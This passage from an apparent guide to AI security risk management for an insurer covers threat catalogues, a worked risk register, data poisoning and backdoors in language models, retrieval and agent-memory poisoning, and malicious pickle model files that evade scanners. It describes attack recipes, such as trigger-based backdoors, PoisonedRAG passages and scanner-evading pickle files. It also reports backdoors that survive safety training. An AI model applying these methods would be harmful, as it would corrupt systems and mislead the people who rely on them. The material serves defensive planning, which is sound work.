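An AI bill of materials generated for a downloaded model may lack useful information about its risks. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran OWASP's generator on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The generated files contained every required field, but information on limitations, safety risks and responsible use was often weak or missing. The required fields were probably present because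 the tool writes the required structure itself, while the gaps reflect what publishers left out. An empty field for the base model is therefore something to ask the publisher about.

The insurer can produce a better bill of materials for its own classifier by generating it during each monthly retraining, when the pipeline has the exact data and code. Even a full bill of materials lists only a system's components, so it omits the claims handler's chatbot and the fact that a stranger can write to the training data through a web form.

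### Three threat catalogues

After listing its assets, the insurer has to work out what could happen to each one. Three free catalogues are useful at different stages.

The AI Exchange, a guide from OWASP, is the best place to start because it matches threats to controls. Its main table links each asset and type of harm to the place where an attacker gets in, a named threat and a list of controls. Readers can narrow the list by answering questions about who trains and runs the model, whether untrusted text reaches the prompt and whether the input is sensitive. The insurer fine-tunes and runs its assistant, so it must address poisoning, leaks of training data and theft. Because the assistant reads other people's invoices, the insurer must also address indirect prompt injection, where the instruction comes from a third party's document. The classifier makes judgements, so the insurer must address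 evasion too.

OWASP also asks what an attacker would gain. A patient usually has no reason to fool a model that diagnoses skin disease, unless compensation depends on the diagnosis. The insurer's classifier does affect money, so evasion belongs in the insurer's risk register.

ATLAS, a database maintained by the American organisation MITRE, is better for learning how attacks unfold. It groups techniques by tactic, which is the attacker's aim at each stage, such as gaining access or removing data. It also contains case studies. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) mentions one on hijacking financial transactions through a company's AI assistant, which is close to the insurer's worry about payments.

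ATLAS includes attack techniques that have not yet appeared in real incidents. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) define three levels of maturity. A "feasible" technique has worked in research, a "demonstrated" one has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and a "realized" one has appeared in a real incident. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that users can now filter techniques by maturity and that MITRE releases updates monthly. A register that cites ATLAS should therefore give the version.

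*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticises ATLAS for relying on documented attacks instead of looking ahead, and for prescribing no controls. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) supports the first complaint by cataloguing threats that ATLAS lacked, drawn from the AI Incident Database and the research literature. The second complaint is only partly fair, because ATLAS does link techniques to mitigations. However, it describes the mitigations so generally that each organisation has to decide what would count as having one in place.

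The taxonomy in NIST AI 100-2e2025 sorts attacks by the attacker's goal and knowledge of the model. It helps the insurer name threats consistently and specify which attackers it is worried about. A thief who has the classifier's weights can test false claims in private, whereas an ordinary claimant has to submit each one and wait for a decision. NIST (2026) plans to attach the taxonomy's attack identifiers to the controls in its overlay for predictive AI. If the insurer records those identifiers in its risk register now, it can match risks to controls when NIST publishes the overlay.

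### The insurer's register

The insurer ranks its risks by expected annual loss, the probability that an event happens within a year multiplied by what it would cost. These five invented entries come from a longer register and describe each risk before treatment.

| Risk | Owner | Probability a year | Loss | Expected loss a year | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of claimants' data | Head of claims | 5% | €2,000,000 | €100,000 | January 2027 |
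| Poisoned retraining of the classifier | Head of data science | 10% | €600,000 | €60,000 | January 2027 |
| Payment fraud by prompt injection | Head of claims | 50% | €80,000 | €40,000 | December 2026 |
| Compromised supplier component | Head of IT | 8% | €500,000 | €40,000 | March 2027 |
| Theft of model weights | Head of data science | 2% | €300,000 | €6,000 | March 2027 |

Each loss needs a short explanation, or nobody will be able to revise it. The €2,000,000 is €50 for each of 40,000 past claims, to cover letters, lawyers and compensation. The €80,000 is the €30,000 an attacker could collect over a weekend plus €50,000 for investigating and for settling claims by hand in the meantime. The figure for stolen weights leaves out any customer data a thief might extract from them, because the first line already includes it.

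Expected loss also gives the insurer a way to judge whether a control is worth its price. Suppose that locking down the claims archive costs €25,000 a year and cuts the probability of a leak from 5% to 2%:

(5% − 2%) × €2,000,000 = €60,000

The control saves €60,000 a year in expected losses, or €35,000 after its own cost. The expected loss from the leak is then €40,000 a year, and poisoned retraining moves to the top of the list.

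All five losses exceed the insurer's €10,000 limit for a single attack, so each risk needs a treatment or a recorded exception, whatever its rank. Theft of the weights ranks lowest, so the insurer can deal with it last.

### How much the ranking depends on guesses

The insurer has no history of leaks from which to calculate the 5% probability. Somebody proposed it in a meeting and nobody objected. A probability of 1% would have sounded just as reasonable, but it would reduce the expected loss to €20,000 and move the leak from first place to fourth in the ranking.

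The team can deal with this by finding the probability at which a decision changes. The leak ranks first as long as its probability is above 3%, because 3% of €2,000,000 equals the €60,000 for poisoned retraining. If the archive control always removes three fifths of the leak's probability, it pays for itself whenever the starting probability is above about 2.1%. At 1%, it would save only €12,000 a year and cost €25,000. The team therefore doesn't have to agree on an exact probability, only on whether a leak is likelier than about once in 50 years, which is a much narrower question, though still a hard one.

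Outside evidence can inform the guess. If ATLAS classes a technique as realized, at least one attacker has used it, so a probability near zero would need justification. The classification doesn't show how often such attacks happen, though, and the number of unnoticed or unreported attempts is unknown.

#### Harm that doesn't reach the company's accounts

ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an assessment of consequences for individuals and societies, which the insurer's losses in euros don't measure. A claimant whose psychiatric report becomes public might lose a job or a marriage, while the insurer loses €50 for that person. A poisoned classifier could delay honest claims from one district for months, and the insurer might save money during the delay.

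The insurer therefore adds a column for harm to people, with four levels from inconvenience to lasting harm, and fills it in from the AI system impact assessment. Any risk at the top two levels goes to management, whatever its rank by expected loss in euros. Weight theft ranks last by expected loss but now goes to management, because the insurer cannot recover medical details that leak with the weights.

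Converting such harm into euros would allow a single ranking, but the ranking would then depend on the price put on a stranger's privacy, and few readers of the register would notice that. Recording the harm in a separate column keeps that judgement visible.

### Ranges, scales and matrices

Each estimate can have a low and a high value instead of a single figure. The insurer might put the probability of a leak between 1% and 10% and the loss between €500,000 and €4,000,000, which gives an expected loss of €5,000 to €400,000. For payment fraud, a probability of 30% to 80% and a loss of €40,000 to €120,000 give an expected loss of €12,000 to €96,000. The two ranges overlap, so the insurer can't tell from these estimates which risk is larger. But the highest expected loss for the leak is 80 times the lowest, compared with eight times for fraud, so another week of investigation would be more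 useful on the leak.

Multiplying the two lowest values together, and then the two highest, overstates the spread because two lows or two highs will rarely occur together. A simulation that draws thousands of values from each range gives a more realistic spread, but it doesn't make the guessed ranges more accurate.

Many organisations rate risks in words instead. OWASP describes the usual form, a heat map that places each risk by likelihood and impact so that managers can focus on those that are high on both. These scales are quick to use and suit harms that cannot sensibly be priced. They are much less reliable for ranking risks, as a test on the insurer's register shows.

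Suppose a probability is low below 10%, medium from 10% to below 50%, and high from 50%, and a loss is low below €100,000, medium from €100,000 to below €1,000,000, and high from €1,000,000. Low counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, and the risk score is the probability rating multiplied by the loss rating.

| Risk | Expected loss a year | Score | Score if medium probability starts at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
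| Leak of claimants' data | €100,000 | 3 | 6 |
| Poisoned retraining | €60,000 | 4 | 4 |
| Payment fraud | €40,000 | 3 | 3 |
| Supplier component | €40,000 | 2 | 4 |
| Weight theft | €6,000 | 2 | 2 |

With the original boundaries, poisoned retraining moves above the leak in the ranking, and the supplier component ties with weight theft, although the supplier component's expected loss is almost seven times as large. The matrix ranks only six of the ten pairs of risks in the same order as their expected losses. Moving one boundary from 10% to 5% puts the leak first, even though the information about leaks is unchanged.

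The euro figures are guesses too, so agreement with them proves little, but the matrix starts from the same guesses and discards most of the information in them. A risk rated medium on both scales can have an expected loss anywhere from €10,000 to almost €500,000. Finer scales reduce this problem but don't remove it.

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) takes a different approach to likelihood, using fixed rules to rate how feasible an attack is. It divides the mitigations that ATLAS lists for a technique into core and optional ones, then derives a feasibility level from which of them an organisation has in place. It scores impact separately. Two assessors with the same evidence should reach the same level, which fits the ISO/IEC 42001 requirement for consistent and comparable results. Somebody still has to decide which mitigations are core, and feasibility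 is not the same as probability, since an easy attack may never happen if nobody benefits from it.

A 400-person insurer should probably use ranges for the few risks where a financial decision depends on the estimate, and a scale with written boundaries for the rest. It should not multiply the scale's scores and treat the product as a measurement.

### Signs of a bad register

A reader can spot a poor register without knowing much about the system. The most serious sign is that no entry mentions a place where outsiders can supply data or files to the system. The register may cover stolen laptops and weak passwords thoroughly, but whoever wrote it probably treated the AI as an ordinary database and overlooked the invoices, claim forms and downloaded models that feed it.

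If twenty risks in the register all have medium likelihood and medium impact, that is another warning sign. It suggests that someone filled in the form without assessing each risk, and the scores can't help anyone decide what to do first. Two risks can still have the same total with different likelihoods and impacts, as payment fraud and the supplier component do at €40,000.

Every line also needs an owner with the authority to act. The owner should be one person rather than "IT department", because each person in a department can assume that a colleague is dealing with it. Finally, every line needs a date, because without one it might describe last year's system or a classifier that the insurer has since replaced.

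## Data poisoning: protecting training data and retrieval stores

Poisoned retraining has an expected loss of €60,000 a year in the insurer's register, the largest on the list once the claims archive is locked down. Some attackers poison data to make a model worse in general. If fraudsters get enough false claims labelled as honest, the fraud classifier misses more fraud of every kind. A small share of the data can do this because fraud is rare. Suppose 100 of the month's 5,000 claims are fraudulent and 30 of those are labelled honest. Only 0.6% of the batch is mislabelled, but the classifier has lost 30% of its examples of fraud. A test on claims with reliable labels should reveal the damage.

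Other attackers plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. A fraudster could submit many small claims containing the phrase "my brother-in-law collected it", all of which end up labelled honest. The classifier may then pass any claim with that phrase and judge all other claims as before. Ordinary tests don't contain the phrase, so they don't reveal the backdoor.

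An attacker can also corrupt a model's answers on a single subject without using a trigger. Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated such an attack on The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models, in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens, or one in 100,000, with medical misinformation made the resulting models more likely to pass on medical errors.

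### Where bad data gets in

Developers of language models take much of their training text from the public web. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini and colleagues described two ways an attacker could place chosen content in web-scale datasets and studied the feasibility of both attacks on ten popular datasets. At the time, they knew of no real attack of this kind.

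Split-view poisoning exploits datasets that list web addresses instead of storing copies of the pages. The person who compiled the list saw one version of a page, but anyone who downloads the dataset later gets whatever is there at the time. An attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and replace its content. Buying enough domains for an effective attack costs roughly $1,000 in many cases, and as little as $60 in some, according to *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency, the cyber security agency CISA, the FBI and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK.

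In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker edits a page shortly before it is copied into a dataset. Wikipedia, for example, publishes a snapshot of its pages twice a month. Volunteers may undo a malicious edit within the hour, but it stays in the snapshot. The same guidance cites an analysis estimating that up to 6.5% of Wikipedia was vulnerable to this attack, though this figure does not measure actual tampering.

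The insurer gathers no web data, but the publisher of its base model probably did. The insurer's own exposure begins with the 40,000 past claims in its fine-tuning set. Claimants wrote much of that text, and some of them may have lied. A company that pays contractors to write or label examples also gives them an opportunity to poison the data.

Attackers can also manipulate labels and user feedback. If the insurer fine-tuned its assistant on the answers that claimants rated highest, a group of claimants could give high ratings to answers that promise generous payments, and no single rating would look suspicious.

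Fraud can corrupt the live data used for monthly retraining without anyone tampering with the labels. The insurer labels a claim as honest if it paid the claim and nobody disputed it, so a small fraud that succeeds becomes an example of honesty. The classifier makes this worse because nobody investigates claims with low fraud scores, so they are labelled honest too. The insurer can interrupt this loop by investigating 100 randomly chosen low-scoring claims each month and correcting the labels accordingly.

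### How many documents a backdoor needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the training data. Researchers used to measure poison as a percentage of that data, which implied that larger models were safer because they train on more text and an attacker would have to write more poison.

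The researchers trained language models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran every combination three times, which gave 72 models. Each poisoned document began with the opening of an ordinary text, followed by a short trigger and several hundred random tokens.

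The backdoor made a model write gibberish after the trigger. To detect it, the team gave each model 300 ordinary text openings, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of its output. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, so gibberish scores very high. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had been trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

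Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion, so the poisoned share was:

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

Earlier experiments assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the data. For the same model, that would take about 155,000 documents of this length.

#### Why the figure of 250 does not apply to every backdoor

Gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant because any nonsense counts as success. A backdoor that makes an agent pay one kind of false claim, with plausible reasons, requires the model to do something specific and do it well. Anthropic, whose researchers ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, notes that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors in code or to bypass safety guardrails. It also says it is unclear whether the pattern continues in models larger than those tested.

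The team measured the gibberish backdoor before the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. That training may weaken or remove a backdoor. In a separate test, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that switched a 6.9-billion-parameter model from English to German. After they trained the model to answer German questions in English, the backdoor almost disappeared. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model from OpenAI, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%.

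These results offer only limited reassurance, because the researchers knew which behaviour to train against. A publisher who doesn't know a backdoor exists can't choose examples to counter it. The paper also cites 2024 experiments by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors survived safety training, particularly in larger models, though that team had not planted them during pretraining.

An attacker also has to get the documents into the dataset, which Anthropic argues was already the main obstacle, more than the number of documents needed. Getting them in is much easier at an insurer that trains on whatever customers send in.

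#### Fine-tuning takes dozens of examples

The fine-tuning experiments are closer to the insurer's situation, and their backdoor was harmful. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model with as many parameters as the claims assistant, to refuse dangerous requests unless three invented Latin-sounding words followed. The attack needed roughly the same number of poisoned examples with 1,000 clean examples as with 100,000.

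They fitted a formula to the results, in which n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples:

success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

For the insurer's fine-tuning set of 40,000 examples, the formula gives a success rate of about 51% with 20 poisoned examples and 77% with 30. With 20 poisoned examples, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples only lowers the rate from 61% to 49%. The authors warn that other formulas would fit the same results. Obeying dangerous requests is also a different behaviour from approving false claims. The estimate is still good enough to rule out the common safety margin that tolerates a fixed percentage of doubtful records. A 1% margin would allow 400 in this dataset, more than ten times as many as the attack seems to need.

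### Retrieval stores and agent memory

Poisoning a retrieval store doesn't require training the model. The search picks the few passages closest in meaning to a question, so an attacker's passage only has to be among those few. Adding millions of legitimate documents on other subjects doesn't displace it.

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack built on this basis. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the technical term for answering questions with the help of a retrieval store. For the attack to work, the search has to select a malicious passage, and the model has to give the attacker's answer after reading it. The researchers met the first condition by copying the expected question word for word into the passage. For the second, they had GPT-4 write about 30 words of false background, such as a claim that Tim Cook had left Apple to run OpenAI.

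The researchers added five such passages for each of 100 questions to a store of 2,681,468 texts. The search returned five texts per question, and the model, Google's PaLM 2, gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time. The attacker needed no access to the model, the search software or the existing documents. When the passages contained only the copied question, they reached the model every time but produced the attacker's answer in only 3% of cases, compared with 69% when they contained only the false background.

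The attack was weaker against an agent that could search several times before answering, with success rates of 72%, 58% and 52% on three sets of questions. It was also weaker when the search returned more than five texts, because the results then included clean texts as well as the five malicious ones. However, *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents a method that needs only one poisoned text per question, so limiting how many documents each person can add to a store is a poor defence.

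In all these tests the attacker could write to the store and knew the question in advance. The insurer can't hide the questions, because anyone can guess that claimants will ask how to get paid, but it can control who writes to the store. It can let only a few employees add or edit documents, require a second person to approve each change, and keep claimants' uploads separate. The assistant should also log which passages it used for each answer. If it tells a claimant that storm damage needs no photograph, the head of claims can then find the guide that contains the mistake.

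#### Memory that the agent writes

Some agents keep notes from one conversation and consult them in later ones. This memory is a kind of retrieval store that the agent writes itself, often in response to something an outsider has typed, so restricting which employees can edit it doesn't help. Suppose the insurer gave its assistant a memory and a claimant told it that a certain garage's invoices never need checking. The assistant might save this as a fact and apply it to someone else's claim weeks later, when no one is looking at the original conversation any more.

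The simplest precaution is to give every claimant a separate memory, so that a false note can affect only the person who planted it. Each note should record its date and the conversation it came from, and should expire when the claim closes. Payment rules, like the €500 limit, belong in the payment software. Hidden instructions in documents can also reach memory, and the plan should cover those under prompt injection.

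### Records, hashes and signatures

For each claim in the training set, the insurer needs a provenance record, which shows where the data came from and what has happened to them since. It should give the policy number, the bank account, the garage or doctor involved, the date, and the name of whoever set or changed the label. Without these details, the insurer can't count how many claims came from one source, or find the others from that source after discovering a bad one. But a complete record can still contain false information, for example when a fraudster uses a stolen identity.

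Hashes show whether data have changed. Carlini and colleagues supplied changes to the most popular download program for web-scale datasets so that it could check each item's hash. If a list's compiler records a hash for every page, the program can reject pages that someone altered later, which stops split-view poisoning. Checking hashes doesn't stop frontrunning, because the malicious edit is already on the page when the compiler computes the hash.

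A digital signature also identifies who approved the data. Only the holder of a secret key can produce it, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. The NSA recommends signing the original dataset, having each person sign the changes they make, and keeping every version in a database that only allows additions. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, the operators should abort the run and audit the data.

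With these measures, an intruder who gets into the storage folder can't relabel 30 frauds as honest without being detected. The insurer can test this by changing one label in a copy of the batch and confirming that training doesn't start. But hashes and signatures show only that data are unchanged since someone approved them, not that they are true. A claims handler who believed a false claim will sign the wrong label in good faith, and the checks will pass.

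### Capping each source

The insurer decides that no source may supply more than 10 of the 5,000 claims in a monthly batch. It still processes the eleventh claim as usual but leaves it out of the training data. An attacker who wants to place 250 poisoned claims in one month then needs:

250 ÷ 10 = 25 identities

The figure of 250 comes from experiments in which language models wrote gibberish, so it is only a planning figure for a fraud classifier. Even so, with the cap, an attack that one person could have carried out requires 25 policies, 25 sets of documents and 25 bank accounts, which give the insurer more chances to detect it.

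How well the cap works depends on what counts as a source. If the insurer counts only claimants, one dishonest garage can organise all 25 of them, so the insurer should also count garages, doctors, brokers and bank accounts. Ten claims a month is a reasonable limit for a garage but far too high for a private customer, who might make one claim in several years. A limit of two per claimant would raise the number of identities the attacker needs to 125 and exclude very few honest claims.

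The cap gives little protection against attacks that need fewer examples. If 30 poisoned claims are enough, as the fine-tuning formula suggests for language models, an attacker needs only three identities to supply them. Lowering the cap to one claim per identity would force the attacker to use 30, but it would also remove most of the claims from large honest garages and make the training data less typical of the business.

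Slow poisoning is harder to stop, and its success depends on how the insurer retrains. If the insurer trains each new classifier from scratch on the latest month's 5,000 claims, the previous month's poisoned claims are no longer included. If it uses the past 12 months, or 60,000 claims, a source that contributes 10 claims every month has 120 in the training set, so an attacker needs only three identities to place 250 poisoned claims. If the insurer continues training last month's model, the effects of old poison may persist in the weights, although Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data gradually weakened their backdoors.

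The insurer should therefore apply the cap to the whole training set as well as to the monthly batch. With a limit of 10 claims per source in any 12 months, the attacker needs 25 identities again, but can introduce about two a month, which is much less conspicuous than 25 at once. A patient attacker with enough real customers or cooperative garages can still succeed.

### Filtering the data

The NSA recommends searching for statistical anomalies before training and removing suspicious records. This works well against crude poison; documents that end in hundreds of random tokens, for example, should be easy to find. But an attacker who knows about the filter can use a language model to write normal sentences instead. When Zou and colleagues tried to detect their malicious passages by perplexity, any threshold that caught most of them also flagged a large share of the clean texts. Removing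 exact duplicates had no effect on the attack, because GPT-4 had worded each passage differently.

Even with a good filter, people have to review the claims it flags. Suppose a filter catches 80% of poisoned claims and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If 25 of the month's 5,000 claims are poisoned, it flags 20 of them and misses five. It also flags about 50 honest claims, so someone has to review about 70 in total. If the reviewer deletes everything unusual, the training data loses the rare but honest claims that are most important for the classifier to learn from.

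Filters that look for sudden change can also miss slow poisoning, because an attacker can choose the pace and make the effects look like data drift, the natural change in incoming data over time. The NSA suggests that gradual changes in a model's performance more likely reflect drift, while abrupt ones more likely indicate an attack. This is a sensible first guess about the cause, but a poor basis for closing an investigation.

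The same guidance suggests adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues found that mixing 100 times as much clean data with the poison barely weakened backdoors, which casts doubt on this advice. Training on clean data after the poisoned examples worked much better and eventually brought the success rate of one fine-tuning backdoor close to zero. The insurer could copy this by finishing each retraining with claims that its investigators have checked individually. But if the classifier behaves at all like the language model, which needed tens of thousands of clean examples, this would take far more checked claims than a small firm is likely to have.

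Splitting the data among several models is another option. The NSA mentions combining models so that poison affects only some of them. If the insurer trained five classifiers on separate fifths of the batch and took a majority vote, each would get about 50 of 250 poisoned claims. If the attack's success depends on the absolute number of poisoned examples, splitting the data weakens it more than adding clean data does. However, each classifier would also get only about 20 of the month's 100 frauds.

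#### Harmful traits in harmless-looking data

Content filters rely on bad training data containing something bad. Cloud and colleagues found an exception in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their procedure. The researchers told one language model, the teacher, to display a trait such as an obsession with cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on these sequences, which never mentioned cats. The student sometimes picked up the obsession.

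The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and in a smaller open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A filter that checks the numbers can't remove the trait, because no individual sequence expresses it.

Researchers disagree about how widely this happens. As its title indicates, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a common method of training an adapter. If so, fine-tuning the whole model may avoid the problem. But a company of 400 people is likely to use adapters because they are cheap, so it would probably still be exposed.

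The insurer could face this if it used another language model to write artificial claims for fine-tuning its assistant. Reading those claims would not prove they were safe. The provenance record should therefore name the model that wrote them, its version and the prompt. If the insurer later learns that this model was compromised, it can find and discard everything the model produced.

### Testing the trained model

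The insurer's fixed set of test claims detects a general loss of quality well but a backdoor poorly. Suppose the test set contains 200 frauds and a classifier must catch at least 170 to pass. A classifier that normally catches 180 could miss every fraud involving one garage and still pass with 177 or 178, because only two or three of the frauds it would have caught involve that garage.

Experiments show that poisoned language models can score as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned one Llama model on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, and compared it with a model fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples. The poisoned model scored higher on all three general benchmarks, possibly because its training data were more varied. The models that Alber and colleagues poisoned with medical misinformation matched clean ones on standard medical benchmarks. *Adversarial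 prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports similar results for versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on poisoned medical examples.

Checking a model's answers against an independent source can work better. Alber and colleagues compared medical answers with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease, and caught 91.9% of harmful content. The insurer could similarly check its assistant's statements about cover against the policy terms. Fraud is harder to check this way because no database lists which claims are honest.

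#### Searching for the trigger

A tester can also look for the trigger itself by adding likely phrases to an input and watching for a change in the output. Random guessing is impractical because a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens allows 8 × 10¹⁵ three-token sequences, which would take about 250,000 years to test at 1,000 a second. Close guesses don't help much either. The poisoned Llama model complied with 96% of dangerous requests that carried the right trigger, but still refused 93% of those that carried a similar one.

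Researchers have better methods, such as working backwards from a model's internal calculations to a likely trigger. Souly and colleagues describe detection as an open problem, partly because a trigger can be a writing style, a sentence structure or a reference to an event after the model's release, as well as a phrase.

Because the insurer holds the training data, it can list each month the phrases, garages and postcodes that occur at least 20 times and only in claims labelled honest. It can then insert each of them into known frauds and see whether the fraud score drops sharply. Many items on the list will be innocent, such as "stone hit the windscreen", and a trigger made from a combination of ordinary details could go undetected. The search also works only if the poisoned records contain the trigger. In 2025, Bouaziz and colleagues trained a model to respond to a secret prompt that never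 appeared in its data.

### Review before retraining

Before each retraining, a person should decide whether the batch is fit to use. Reading all 5,000 claims is impractical, and a random sample gives limited assurance. If 25 claims are poisoned and the reviewer reads 200, the chance of seeing at least one is:

1 − (1 − 200 ÷ 5,000)²⁵ ≈ 64%

A reviewer may also see a poisoned claim without recognising it. The reviewer will do better to concentrate on labels that changed after payment, sources close to their cap, new customers with several claims, and claims that last month's classifier would have classified differently. The head of data science can sign off the batch, but someone from the claims department should do the review, because a data scientist may not notice that a garage charges for parts the car doesn't have.

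The insurer should keep each batch for as long as it uses any model trained on it. Anthropic thinks poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because the attacker must commit to the poisoned examples first and the defender can then inspect the data and the model. Deleting the batch after training gives up this advantage and makes it harder to choose a clean model to restore if poisoning is discovered.

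The team estimates that these measures would cost €20,000 a year and reduce the probability of poisoned retraining from 10% to 4%:

(10% − 4%) × €600,000 = €36,000

They are worth buying, and they leave an expected loss of €24,000 a year. But they only make a successful attack less likely. One would still cost €600,000, because a poisoned classifier could pass false claims for months before anyone noticed. The insurer therefore also has a person check every claim above €3,000, whatever score the classifier gives it, because this control doesn't depend on clean data. The team thinks this would cut the loss from an attack to €150,000 and the expected loss to €6,000 a year. One attack could still cost 15 times the insurer's limit of €10,000, so a manager has to fund further controls or sign an exception with a review date.

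## Models, datasets and software from outside suppliers

The insurer's register lists an expected loss of €40,000 a year from a compromised supplier component. An attacker who gets into a supplier's software may be able to run programs on the insurer's machines and use any passwords stored there, whereas someone who poisons the training data can only influence what the fraud classifier learns.

### From the base model to the running assistant

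The claims assistant starts as a model downloaded from a public model repository. Engineers use an automated build system to combine the model with ready-made Python software packages in a container image, a bundle that runs the same way on any machine. The insurer is also considering a hosted model, which would run on the supplier's machines, to translate foreign repair invoices.

| Component | The insurer's use of it | What an attacker gains there |
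|---|---|---|
| Model repository | Source of the base model | The chance to swap the model for everyone who downloads it by name |
| Weight file | 16 gigabytes of base model | In some formats, a program that runs when the file opens; in any format, a backdoor |
| Datasets | Public sample invoices for tests | Influence over test results, and a way to run code if the dataset comes with a loading script |
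| Python packages | Loading the model, calling the payment software | Everything the assistant's program can reach, including the payment key |
| Container image | Ready-made operating system and drivers | The same access, renewed at every restart |
| Build system | Assembling and deploying each version | Code in every new version, and the passwords used for deployment |
| Cloud host | Rented machines | Weights, claims data and the contents of memory |
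| Model API | Planned translation service | Every invoice the insurer sends, and control over the translations |

A well-known supplier lowers these risks but doesn't remove them. Hugging Face itself suffered a break-in in July 2026.

### Model files that run code

Many developers save models with pickle, a standard Python module for writing objects to a file. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python carries them out when it loads the file. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that two instructions are enough for an attack. The first fetches the Python function that runs operating system commands, and the second calls it with the attacker's command, which runs while the model is loading. *Beyond F1* (2026) notes that Python's documentation warns of this danger.

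Safetensors, a format designed for weights, stores arrays of numbers with their names and shapes, and contains no instructions for a program to execute. For pickle files, PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, offers a partial alternative in the form of a restricted mode that accepts only weights and simple values.

Both options leave out the code that defines the model's structure, so the insurer has to get it separately. If it comes from the same unknown publisher as the weights, the insurer is still running untrusted code. The insurer should use the definition in an established library and refuse models that require custom code.

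Formats that store a whole model are riskier, even when they look like plain text. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, examined Keras, another machine learning library, whose files describe a model's layers in text. They wrote a file that named a Python function for running commands as one of the layers, and Keras ran the function. They found six previously unknown flaws in Keras and a second library, Skops, all in features the developers had presented as secure. The developers have fixed the flaws, but Google's security team told the researchers that it no longer regarded Keras's "safe mode" as a security boundary.

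Such labels still influence people. The same team showed 53 practitioners two versions of a loading script. With safe mode off, 44 worried that the model could run code, but with it on, only eight did. The insurer's plan should therefore name the permitted format and loading settings, because an engineer can't tell from "we only use safe files" which ones are allowed.

A safe file format does not remove a backdoor trained into the model. The backdoor is part of the weights, so converting a poisoned model from pickle to safetensors produces a file that is safe to open but still contains the backdoor.

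### How many public files are dangerous

Pickle remains common. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found pickle files in 929 (9.3%), including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

Far fewer files are known to be malicious. Hugging Face had scanned 8,859 of the pickle files and labelled 21 (about 0.24%) as unsafe. That figure may be too high, because the researchers appear to have judged all 21 harmless when testing scanners on them.

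Digregorio and colleagues cite two other counts. By April 2025 the security company Protect AI had scanned 1.41 million repositories and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. A separate three-month study of Hugging Face found 91 malicious models. Protect AI's count includes warnings about harmless files, and the three-month study could have missed attacks that the researchers did not recognise. The insurer cannot use either count to work out the probability that its next download is malicious, but together they suggest that attacks happen but are rare.

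#### What scanners get wrong

A scanner inspects a file without loading it. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless files. This probably overstates the usual false-alarm rate, because the sample seems to consist of files that Hugging Face had either labelled unsafe or not scanned.

False alarms matter because malicious files are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 files are malicious, and a scanner catches all 10 but also flags 25% of the others:

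25% × 9,990 ≈ 2,500 false alarms

A reviewer would have to dismiss about 250 harmless files for every real attack, and would probably stop reading the warnings carefully long before finding one.

Scanners also miss attacks. Qin and colleagues tested three, and none could finish scanning files packaged to exploit differences between how a scanner and a machine learning library locate the contents. One of them, ModelScan, passed every file that used a lookup table inside pickle to disguise which function it was calling. The researchers' own scanner, DITTO, detected all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged 0.7% of harmless ones. But they assembled that collection themselves, and attackers have not yet had time to adapt to the tool.

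A model file can be labelled safe because the scanners cannot read its format. With Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded working exploits for the flaws they had found, several weeks after the flaws became public. The site labelled two of the files "Safe" because none of its scanners supported the Skops format.

The insurer can avoid much of this by accepting only safetensors files. A scan is still worth running because it takes little effort and catches crude attacks, but a clean result should not count as approval.

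### Compromised packages and abandoned names

#### Ultralytics, December 2024

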